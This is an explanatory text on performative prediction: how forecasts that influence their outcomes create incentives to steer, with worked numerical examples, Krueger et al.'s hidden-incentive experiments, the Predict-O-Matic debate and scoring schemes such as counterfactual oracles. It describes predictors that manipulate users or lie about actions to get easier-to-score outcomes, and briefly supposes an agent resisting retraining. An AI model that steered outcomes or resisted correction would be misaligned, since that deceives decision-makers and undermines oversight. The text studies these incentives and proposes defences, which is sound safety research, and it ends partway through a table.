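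The secret schedule is a list of random-looking choices that the robot already knows and the burglar doesn't. It lets the robot predict its own actions perfectly without helping the burglar.

A reward for self-prediction also discourages the kind of improvement that Self-AIXI makes. Suppose an agent with two buttons assigns a 75% probability to pressing A next and 25% to pressing B. If B brings more reward, Self-AIXI presses B and updates its self-model. An agent that cares only about predicting its own next press would instead press A, because under the logarithmic score it would lose 0.42 bits by pressing A and 2 bits by pressing B. Pressing A makes A still more probable next time, so the agent's initial probabilities create a habit that confirms them.

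Such an agent might accept a worse first prediction if that led to a habit that was easier to maintain. If its horizon were long enough, it might also resist retraining, since retraining would change its behaviour and make its predictions about itself wrong for a while. It would have less reason to resist if the new behaviour were easier to predict.

### Actions as beliefs that come true

A 2026 post on an AI forum goes further and defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when a predictor has it. In the post, the predictor is connected to a device that turns some of its beliefs into behaviour. For example, someone who believes that they are about to pick up a glass of water will pick it up. The post proposes this definition as a way to understand large language models, which learn to predict text and can use their output to affect the world, without assuming that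 they have a reward or utility function.

The post also defines a goal as something that the predictor expects and that requires its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for the person with the glass. Sunrise isn't a goal, because it will happen whatever the person does. Freezing to death isn't one either, because the person doesn't expect it, even though they could bring it about.

The author acknowledges that the simple definition doesn't distinguish actions from their consequences, since believing that you will be hydrated also makes it more likely that you will be. The author proposes counting only the smallest set of beliefs about the predictor through which it affects the rest of the world. Picking up the glass then counts as an action, but being hydrated doesn't.

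Long-term goals are harder to explain as predictions. A future Olympic champion may not have expected to win a medal when they started training, so winning wouldn't have counted as a goal. The author suggests that such an aim might be a bias so strong that other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adapt to it instead of overturning it. The predictor would then resemble an agent with a fixed target distribution. The author doesn't yet have a full mathematical model and doesn't know how to resolve circular dependencies between smaller predictors that predict one another.

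The definition also leaves out beliefs that make themselves false. In one of Greaves's other cases, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x when her credence is x. Her belief influences the outcome as much as Bob's does, but greater confidence makes her promotion less likely, so believing in the promotion doesn't count as an action.

A more serious gap is that the definition doesn't explain why a predictor acts on one belief rather than another. Either "I will pick up the glass" or "I will leave it on the table" may come true if the predictor believes it. If the predictor succeeds in picking up the glass 95% of the time but can always leave it alone, the first belief leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the outcome and the second leaves none. A predictor that chose between these beliefs for accuracy alone would therefore leave the glass on the table, even if it was very thirsty. Explaining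 why it would drink requires something besides accuracy, such as a bias towards expecting to be hydrated or a reward for drinking.

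## Whether trained predictors learn to steer outcomes

Training a system to predict does not necessarily make it an agent that acts to make its predictions come true. A prediction-seeking agent compares its options and takes the one with the highest expected score. A trained predictor is a program whose parameters (adjustable numbers) are changed slightly by a learning algorithm after each outcome. It learns to steer outcomes only if the algorithm favours forecasts because of the effects they had.

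Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. Their example is a news site whose software recommends articles by predicting what users will click. Some users are harder to predict than others, so an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away is present. It stays hidden if the learning algorithm gets no information about how the recommendations change the audience.

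### Correcting a forecast and rewarding it

In the fundraising appeal, a forecast of p makes the true probability of success f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p. The accurate forecast is 0.6, and the one with the lowest expected Brier loss is 0.675. Which of the two a predictor learns depends on how it is trained.

Supervised learning, the usual way to train a predictor, treats the outcome as given. After each appeal, the algorithm works out how a slightly different forecast would have scored against the outcome that occurred, and moves the parameters in the better direction. In reinforcement learning, the forecaster instead tries various forecasts, and the algorithm makes the ones that scored well more frequent. Those scores already include whatever the forecasts did to the outcomes. On average, the two methods follow different slopes:

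```
outcome held fixed (supervised):         2(p − f(p))
effect counted (reinforcement):          2(p − f(p)) + 0.3 × (1 − 2p)
```

The first slope is zero at 0.6, so supervised learning stops there. The second slope is −0.06 at that point, so raising the forecast still lowers the loss, and reinforcement learning continues to 0.675. Both cases have the same scoring rule and the same appeals.

A learner may take a long time to learn the exaggeration, because it lowers the expected loss by only about 1%, and the loss on a single appeal varies far more than that by chance. The learner would need about 30,000 appeals with each forecast before the average losses differed by two standard errors. In the version where the public responds more strongly, claiming certainty lowers the loss from 0.24 to 0.20, and about 420 appeals with each forecast are enough.

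### Retraining on the results of the last forecast

Developers often retrain a model when its data change. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default, so the data no longer match the model. The bank then retrains on the new data, and the cycle repeats.

The paper compares the possible results with a biased coin. The model sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the effect of the feature itself and ε is the strength of the model's influence. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the results for X = +1 are:

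| How the developer chooses θ | θ | Forecast | True probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits data from before anyone used the model | μ | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.234 |
| Retrains until the model stops changing | μ/(1 − ε) | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Minimises the loss with the model's effect counted | μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

Retraining leads to the performatively stable model, which is accurate. The performatively optimal model in the last row scores better by being wrong. To calculate it, the developer would have to know how the data respond to the model, and *Performative Prediction* assumes that developers generally don't. Retraining doesn't require this knowledge, because each round fits the latest data.

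The paper proves that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

The guarantee doesn't cover the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, because near 0.6 the true probability changes by more than the forecast does. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, counts the share that suffer runs, and publishes that share as its next forecast. Each new forecast is then f applied to the last one, and f has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

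| Retraining round | First forecast 0.5 | First forecast 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Retraining takes every starting forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and every one above 0.6 to 0.9. A newspaper that starts at exactly 0.6 stays there, so 0.6 counts as performatively stable, but any small deviation from it grows by about 22% per round. Retraining therefore need not return to a performatively stable forecast after a disturbance.

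Nobody in this example is trying to cause or prevent a run, yet the first forecast determines whether 10% or 90% of the banks suffer one. A newspaper that fitted its first model to data from a financial crisis might start at 0.7. Luck can also affect the outcome, because with only 100 banks per round, a newspaper that starts at 0.65 has about a one in ten chance that its next forecast will be below 0.6.

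Oesterheld and colleagues regard this kind of training as potentially safer than maximising the score, because the forecasts are honest and the system doesn't choose its fixed point to serve any goal. That is an advantage over a forecaster that announces a run is certain because certain forecasts score well. But it doesn't help depositors whose newspaper happened to start at 0.7. The newspaper's record wouldn't reveal the problem either, because, as Perdomo puts it, the data that a stable predictor induces can't refute its optimality.

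### The forum debate over the Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, writers on an AI forum debated whether a powerful predictor would learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Much of the discussion concerned a short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, whose characters disagree about what it will do. An intern points out that several different predictions might each be self-fulfilling, so the machine will somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs closer to what has happened, so they may cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events their rivals didn't foresee. The story's author later explained that none of the characters was meant to be entirely right.

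*Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* makes a more specific case for concern. Self-supervised learning trains a system to fill in hidden parts of its data, such as the next word of a text. The post considers an interactive environment, where the system's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. For example, engineers might ask the system to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whatever it names.

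The system may have to look ahead to predict well. For example, whether "a" or "an" follows "I bought" depends on the word after it. The system might therefore generate several possible continuations and choose the most plausible. If articles on pyrite are confusing and articles on hematite are clear, the system may answer "hematite" because the articles that follow will be easier to predict.

A commenter objected that this would be a mistake in the system's probabilities, as this example shows. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.6 to the answer being pyrite and 0.4 to it being hematite. Any particular pyrite article has a probability of one in a million, and any particular hematite article one in a thousand.

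```
answer plus one specific article:   pyrite   0.6 × 0.000001 = 0.0000006
                                    hematite 0.4 × 0.001    = 0.0004
answer plus all possible articles:  pyrite   0.6 × 1        = 0.6
                                    hematite 0.4 × 1        = 0.4
```

A system that compares single continuations picks hematite, while one that adds up the probabilities of all the continuations picks pyrite, because some pyrite article is certain to follow that answer. The post accepts the objection but says practical systems will probably use shortcuts that sometimes get this wrong. When such a system learns that a likely answer would lead to unlikely text, it should raise the probability of the text, but it may lower the probability of the answer instead.

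The same commenter also argued that gradient descent would remove manipulative predictions. In the post's other example, the system outputs a plea for help from inside a computer chip to get someone to feed it a long string of zeros, which are easy to predict. The plea is a bad prediction of the next words, so training makes it less likely. The later accuracy on the zeros doesn't offset this, because training credits that accuracy only to the predictions of the zeros.

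This is a strong argument against deliberate sacrifices of accuracy in ordinary supervised training. The post replies that the manipulation could be a side effect of abilities that training rewards, such as looking for patterns and recognising the wider context. But if a side effect often makes predictions worse during training, training should weaken it too. It is more likely to survive if it appears rarely, or only after training has ended. The post leaves testing whether language models behave this way as a "homework problem".

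*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) invited arguments on a related question, whether a predictor would recognise itself in its own picture of the world. One view was that it would treat itself like any other object, much as people have brains without knowing how brains work. Critics replied that training favours simple models, and that a model would be simpler if it represented itself using its own prediction machinery instead of storing a second copy. One critic added that if forecasts affect the future during training, a model that finds its own fixed points (forecasts that remain accurate once issued) will predict better and so be selected. The same critic agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the developer trained the model only on data it couldn't affect and then stopped updating it.

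The participants therefore disagreed less about the training conditions than about what a system would learn under them.

| Source of the argument | What could produce steering | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* | Inputs that depend on earlier outputs, combined with looking ahead | Fixing the data in advance, erasing the system's memory between an output and the inputs it affects, or limiting how far it looks ahead |
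| Replies to that post | Optimising accuracy over a whole series of predictions | Correcting each prediction towards what was observed, and sampling answers according to their probabilities |
| Critics of the view that a predictor wouldn't recognise itself | Training on outcomes that the forecasts affect | Training only on unaffected data, then making no further updates |

The first row's remedies are hard to apply. According to the post, it is feasible to keep a system from experiencing an interaction at first hand, but much harder to keep an intelligent system from inferring that people read its outputs. Two years later, in *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning*, the same writer looked back on an early hope that purely predictive training might be enough to make a very capable AI safe.

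The claim that correction alone doesn't optimise anything has a partial exception. Suppose a person regularly asks a predictor what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Predictions that work well as suggestions come true more often, so the predictor repeats them, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular. Together, the predictor and the person arrive at self-fulfilling predictions, even though the learning algorithm isn't searching for them.

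People may also use a predictor to change the world on purpose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses asking one for plans to reduce the risk from AI, which people would then carry out. The user conditions the model by asking what it would predict if some description were true. Better plans require less likely descriptions, and the paper warns that these raise the risk of the model predicting a malign AI's output. That risk could arise even if training gave the predictor no incentive to steer.

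### Experiments on hidden incentives

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms would exploit their influence on their own data. The learners were tiny by later standards, with two adjustable numbers in one test, a single number in another, and a small neural network in a simulation of news recommendation.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second reduces this to about 1.25, because it removes 1 unit of uncertainty (the first number's variance) and adds 0.25 of divergence (the deliberate error in the second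 prediction).

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this, which is consistent with the forum argument. Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 would later face an easier task, score well and be copied. Gradient descent still pulled each learner back towards 0, but selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their later task easier. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

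In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent was supposed to consider only its present reward and defect. Agents trained without selection defected. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, especially with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

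Cooperation appeared even when the method compared the learners after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues illustrate another mechanism with five cooperating agents. If one starts to defect, it earns 1/2 and the method copies it. On the next step it earns −1/2, the lowest reward in the group, and the method replaces it. An agent that is cooperating now has usually cooperated before, so selection on the present reward alone can favour agents whose earlier actions raised that reward.

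The researchers checked this with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, using no population and again setting the discount factor to 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, so setting a one-step horizon didn't guarantee one-step behaviour. The agent tended to repeat its choices, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting. For these runs, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory and chose its starting state. Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

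The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next. With context swapping, no Q-learning run produced mostly cooperative behaviour, and results with population-based training were nearly the same as those without it. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

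The simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, was closer to a real use. A recommender predicted which article each user would click and displayed that article at the top. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The recommender could become more accurate by learning about its users, by changing their interests, or by losing the unpredictable ones.

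Over 20 trials, selecting recommenders for accuracy made them learn faster and predict better, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training. The simulation guaranteed some change whatever the algorithm did, so these results concern how much selection added. They don't show how large the effect would be on a real site, and the researchers call their model of users extremely crude.

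Context swapping didn't reduce the changes in this simulation. The copies of the audience became less similar as training went on, so when a recommender moved to another copy, different predictions might have worked best there. Context swapping relies on environments that stay similar, which would be hard to arrange for a forecaster that advises one country or one market.

### Forecasters trained on real events

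A developer can train a language model to forecast by asking it about real events, scoring its probabilities and using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Whether this rewards steering depends on when the events take place. If every outcome was settled before training began, the model's answers can't affect it. The reinforcement gradient then has no extra term for the effect of answers on outcomes, so a strictly proper scoring rule again rewards honest probabilities.

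Such a model can still be wrong once people read its forecasts, like the coin model in the first row of the earlier table, whose forecast of 0.600 made the true probability 0.630. The developer may notice the error and train a new version on the latest questions. The new version can't influence these questions because they have already resolved, but the old version's published forecasts did influence them, as in the newspaper's retraining cycle. Using only resolved questions therefore removes the reward for steering during training, but successive versions can still drift towards a fixed point that nobody chose.

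The reward for steering returns if the developer publishes the model's forecasts, waits for the outcomes and trains the model on its own scores. It can also return without further training. Suppose a developer tries two versions on separate sets of appeals and keeps the one with the better record, which amounts to population-based training by hand. If the public responds strongly, a version that always forecasts 1 will have a lower expected loss than one that accurately forecasts 0.6. After several hundred appeals each, the developer will probably keep the version that exaggerates.

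High accuracy on resolved questions can't show whether a model would steer, because steering brings no advantage there. A test has to let the forecasts affect the outcomes and compare the model's errors on published and unpublished forecasts. In the milder version of the appeal, a steering forecaster would publish 0.675, and about 62% of the appeals would succeed. It would take roughly 340 appeals for the gap between the forecast and the success rate to reach two standard errors. Overconfidence could produce the same gap, but the gap should then also appear in the unpublished forecasts.

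## Scoring a forecaster so that it gains nothing by steering

A developer whose forecaster can affect the outcomes it predicts could try to remove the reward for steering by changing how the forecaster is scored. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that choosing a different proper scoring rule isn't enough. Researchers have therefore proposed changing which forecasts count, what the forecaster predicts, how people act on the forecast, or what the payment measures. We can test these proposals on the fundraising appeal, where publishing a forecast of p makes the probability of success f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p. A forecast of 0.6 is accurate, but a forecast of 0.675 gets the best expected Brier score.

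### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast that nobody reads can't influence people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design what they call a counterfactual oracle:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random device erases it with some small probability.
2. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
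3. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best report is the probability of the outcome given that nobody reads it. If half of all appeals succeed when no forecast is published, the oracle reports 0.5 and would gain nothing by exaggerating. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two parallel worlds. The oracle's reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so it has no incentive to influence the actual world.

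However, the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Publishing 0.5 raises the appeal's chance of success to 0.57. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. With one, a company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, the network forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate.

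This kind of error is useful in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted harm. If policymakers would do nothing about Covid without a forecast, the oracle predicts a surge, which they can then act to stop.

The main drawback is that the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. If the device erases 1% of them, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored forecasts to learn a subject must answer about 100,000 questions. Erasing more answers would speed up learning but leave more users without help. Someone also has to find out what happened after each erasure. A question about whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the device has erased the answer.

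*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Users can then read every answer, but the oracle has to know what would happen without its forecasts, and it may rarely observe such cases.

The method can also fail if several oracles answer the same question. Suppose users respond to an erasure by asking a copy of the oracle and publishing its answer. The first oracle then has to predict what will happen when people read the copy's forecast. Both end up reporting 0.6 if each takes the other's report as given, or 0.675 if each treats its own report as evidence of the other's, as in the earlier cooperation example. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second oracle after an erasure. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model would have to erase all their answers to related questions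 together.

The oracle must also maximise only its reward for the current question. If it maximised its total reward across questions, it could use a published answer to persuade the organisers to make future appeals more predictable, and so earn more when the device erased its later forecasts.

### Forecasting the outcome of each response

A forecaster can instead predict what would follow each possible response to the forecast. In the Covid example with a sharp threshold, no single probability of a surge was correct. Boeken and colleagues have the forecaster give one probability for a surge with social distancing and another for a surge without it. In their simplified example, the correct probabilities are 0 with distancing and 1 without it. Policymakers impose distancing because it has the lower probability, and this prevents the surge. Both forecasts remain correct after publication.

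This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. More precisely, once the response is known, the forecast must give no further information about the outcome. The condition fails if a frightening forecast makes people stay at home whatever the government does. The forecaster would then have to condition on people's behaviour as well.

A hidden common cause can also violate the condition. Suppose policymakers impose distancing if either the forecast or a confidential hospital report is bad. If they impose it after a mild forecast, the report must have been bad, whereas after a bad forecast it may have been fine. The probability of a surge under distancing therefore depends on the forecast.

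Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. If every response also keeps occurring, one round of retraining is enough, because the model's forecasts don't change the probabilities it has to learn.

The condition is easier to satisfy for a single government decision than for the behaviour of a crowd. In the fundraising appeal, the forecast influences the outcome through the amount people give. But that amount determines whether the appeal succeeds, so a forecast conditional on it would be useless.

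Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a false one may score better. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a certain outcome, which has probability 0.5 after action A and 0.25 after action B. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast probability and sees only that action's result. The score is the negative of the Brier loss, so higher is better.

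| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.19 |

The forecaster lies about A and so gets the decision-maker to take B, whose outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries A. The forecaster's record looks accurate, but the decision-maker gets the desired outcome half as often.

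A forecaster may also steer decisions towards a question on which it can correct someone else. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a market that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. A company uses it to choose between solar and wind power. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

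In both examples, the forecast for the action taken is correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring can't guarantee even this. If a scoring rule gives some wrong forecast on an easy question a higher expected score than a correct forecast on a harder one, then under some way of making decisions it rewards a false forecast about an action the decision-maker may take, even though the causal condition holds.

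The proof uses a decision-maker who chooses the easier question only after receiving a particular wrong forecast. Suppose the decision-maker chooses B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. Reporting 0.4 for both gives an expected score of −0.21, compared with −0.25 for the truth. If the decision-maker picks an action at random a third of the time and otherwise follows this rule, the false report still scores better, at −0.22 compared with −0.24.

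### Paying for divergence alone

Steering can pay because the expected loss includes entropy as well as divergence. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose charging the forecaster only for the divergence. For the appeal, this is

```
(p − f(p))²  =  (0.7p − 0.42)²  =  0.49 × (p − 0.6)²
```

The best report is again 0.6, which costs nothing, while a forecast of 0.675 costs 0.0028.

The scorer doesn't know f, so they have to estimate the divergence from outcomes, and a single outcome isn't enough. If the true probability is q, the expected value of any payment based on one success or failure is a straight-line function of q, but the divergence (q − p)² is not. Two outcomes are enough. Suppose the scorer publishes the same forecast p for two similar, independent appeals, and records each result y as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Multiplying the two errors gives an estimate that is right on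 average:

```
estimate        =  (y1 − p) × (y2 − p)
expected value  =  (q − p)²
```

With p = 0.6, the charge is 0.16 if both appeals succeed and 0.36 if both fail. If only one succeeds, the charge is −0.24, which is a payment to the forecaster. When q is also 0.6, these average to zero. For n appeals, of which a share s succeed, the estimate is

```
(s − p)²  −  s(1 − s)/(n − 1)
```

The second term removes the average effect of chance on the first.

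The incentive is the same for any sample of two or more appeals, but the charge is very noisy when the sample is small. With two appeals, the charge for an accurate forecast has a standard deviation of 0.24, nearly 90 times the expected penalty for forecasting 0.675. With 100 appeals, the standard deviation is about 0.0034.

The outcomes must also be independent. Suppose each appeal has a 70% chance of success in a good year and 50% in a bad one, with good and bad years equally common. A forecaster that accurately says 0.6 still receives an average penalty of 0.01, because all the appeals in a batch come from the same year. If its forecasts could make the years more alike, it would again have a reason to steer. An election can't be repeated under the same forecast, so this estimate can't be used there.

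Divergence scoring gives every accurate forecast the same score, so the three fixed points in the bank-run example tie. The forecaster no longer has a reason to announce that a run is certain, but an arbitrary tie-break may determine how many banks suffer a run.

The honest and dishonest reports about actions A and B also tie, because the forecast for the action taken is correct in both cases, so the forecaster has no incentive either way. If the decision-maker sometimes took the less promising action, the false forecast for A would score 0.09 worse than the honest one whenever they took A, so honesty would be strictly better.

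### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

Random choices can make ordinary scores work too, if the scorer adjusts the payments. The scorer divides each score by the probability with which the decision-maker chose that action. An unlikely action counts less often, but by the same factor it counts for more, so the probabilities cancel:

```
expected payment  =  sum over actions of  probability × (score / probability)
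                  =  sum of the expected scores for all actions
```

The forecaster can't raise this total by changing the decision. Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time.

| Forecasts for A and B | Expected loss without reweighting | Expected loss with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (true) | 0.244 | 0.438 |
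| 0.2 and 0.25 (false for A) | 0.203 | 0.528 |

Telling the truth has a lower loss than lying only if the loss is reweighted. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same reweighting for several agents that learn to advise one decision-maker.

Chen and colleagues prove that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker therefore sometimes has to take an action they believe is worse. In the example, this lowers the chance of the desired outcome from 50% to 47.5%. If one option is disastrous, the loss could be much larger.

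In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Giving a bad action a very small probability reduces the expected harm but makes the action harder to learn about. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the learner rarely sees the action, and each score for it is multiplied by 1,000. If the scorer has to estimate the probabilities, Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether any estimate of the reweighted score is right on average.

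### Making forecasters compete

A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which ones are good. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no symmetric score can guarantee that a decision-maker who always takes the action whose forecast looks best will take the one they truly prefer. Hudson shows that this guarantee is possible with two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the decision towards an easier question, its rivals' scores rise equally and it gains nothing.

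For each action, the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose Ruth and Tom both know the true probabilities for A and B:

- If Ruth says 0.2 for A and Tom says 0.5, the decision-maker believes Tom and takes A. Ruth loses 0.09 to Tom.
- If both say 0.2 for A, the decision-maker takes B and neither gains. Either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A.
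- If Ruth says 0.6 for B, the decision-maker takes B. Tom, who said 0.25, gains about 0.12.

Hudson proves that when all forecasters know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads the decision-maker to take the action it truly prefers, and the forecast for that action is correct. An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by deviating alone. Some forecasts about other actions can be false in equilibrium, but if one is inaccurate enough, a rival can profit by getting the decision-maker to take the action it describes. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring method with this guarantee must be zero-sum, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

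The actions must be specific enough that the forecasts have little influence beyond which action is chosen. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants without specifying the meals. A prediction that the professor won't enjoy the food might lead them to order something cheap. Listing every meal would create many more options, but the professor could repeatedly divide them into two halves, compare the halves, and discard one. A million options would take about 20 comparisons.

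Hudson tested the idea on small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training algorithm deliberately took into account each forecast's effect on the decision. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's utility soon stopped rising. With competition, overall accuracy and utility kept improving.

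Hudson then retrained models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and further than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on decisions. Hudson suspects this was because the decision-maker took a wider range of actions.

The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose B's probability of success is 0.4 today, which only Ruth knows. Tom knows only that it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, so he says 0.25. Both know that A's probability is 0.5. If Ruth is honest, the decision-maker takes A and she gains nothing. If she says 0.51 for B, the decision-maker takes B. Her divergence is then 0.012 and Tom's is 0.023, so she gains about 0.01 by steering the decision-maker to the worse action.

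Hudson calls this assumption the main theoretical gap. In the experiments, differences between forecasts didn't lead to dishonesty. But those differences came from randomly switching off parts of the same network, so the experiments are a limited test of what happens when one forecaster knows much more than another.

Copies of the same model may create another problem. If each expects the other to give the same report, both expect a reward of zero whatever they report, so neither has an incentive to report honestly. Hudson's training method avoids this by holding the rival's forecast fixed while updating the model.

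### Paying the forecaster in the decision-maker's utility

The decision-maker could instead pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the desired outcome is worth 1, the forecaster can expect a payment of 0.5 if it tells the truth about A and B, and 0.25 if it tells the lie that leads the decision-maker to choose B. Boeken and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with proving that no other report then has a higher expected payment than the truthful one. The proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and that the causal condition holds.

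However, a forecast of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B would score as much as the accurate forecast, because it also leads to A. To reward accuracy, Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus from a proper scoring rule. In the table, this bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss).

| Forecasts for A and B | Action taken | Utility | Utility plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | A | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | A | 0.5 | 0.618 |
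| 0.2 and 0.25 | B | 0.25 | 0.413 |

To guarantee this result in general, the scorer must make the bonus too small to outweigh the difference in utility between any two actions, which requires knowing how small that difference could be.

A decision-maker who needs only advice could ask for a recommendation instead of probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that an expert can have an incentive to recommend the decision-maker's preferred action for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who maximises expected value. The decision-maker then doesn't have to choose at random.

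These payments are not neutral, because they reward the forecaster for bringing about one outcome rather than another. As with the bonus in the bank-run example or Hibbard's model-based utility, someone has to specify the right outcome in advance, and if they describe it badly, the forecaster will steer towards the wrong one. Hudson adds that the method can fail when outcomes change the decision-maker's preferences or their ability to report honestly. For example, a forecaster might gain by recommending actions that make the decision-maker easier to please.

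The forecaster can't steer in this way if its advice doesn't affect the outcome used to judge it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives a rule that scores a recommendation by how valuable following it would have been, whether or not anyone did. For example, a scorer could judge advice to carry an umbrella by whether it rained. The rule doesn't work if the scorer can learn only the result of the action the decision-maker took.

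### Forecasting at short notice

A forecaster has less influence on the outcome if people have little time to respond to the forecast. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid forecasts in Germany and Poland that looked only a short time ahead, because new public-health measures were unlikely to affect the figures much in that time.

A short lead time weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If it cuts the slope of f for the appeal from 0.3 to 0.03 and the fixed point stays at 0.6, the best forecast under the Brier score is about 0.603. The forecast's error falls from 0.0525 to about 0.003.

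How short the lead time has to be depends on how quickly people can react. Depositors, for example, might start a bank run within hours. A short lead time also makes the forecast less useful, because people who can't respond in time to change the outcome can't prevent a disaster either.

### What each method rewards

When the causal condition holds, only one conditional forecast is correct, so the forecaster cannot choose between fixed points. It may still prefer one decision over another. In the table, this preference also counts as a lack of neutrality.

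| Method | Does it reward accuracy? | Is it neutral between fixed points or decisions? | What must the scorer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
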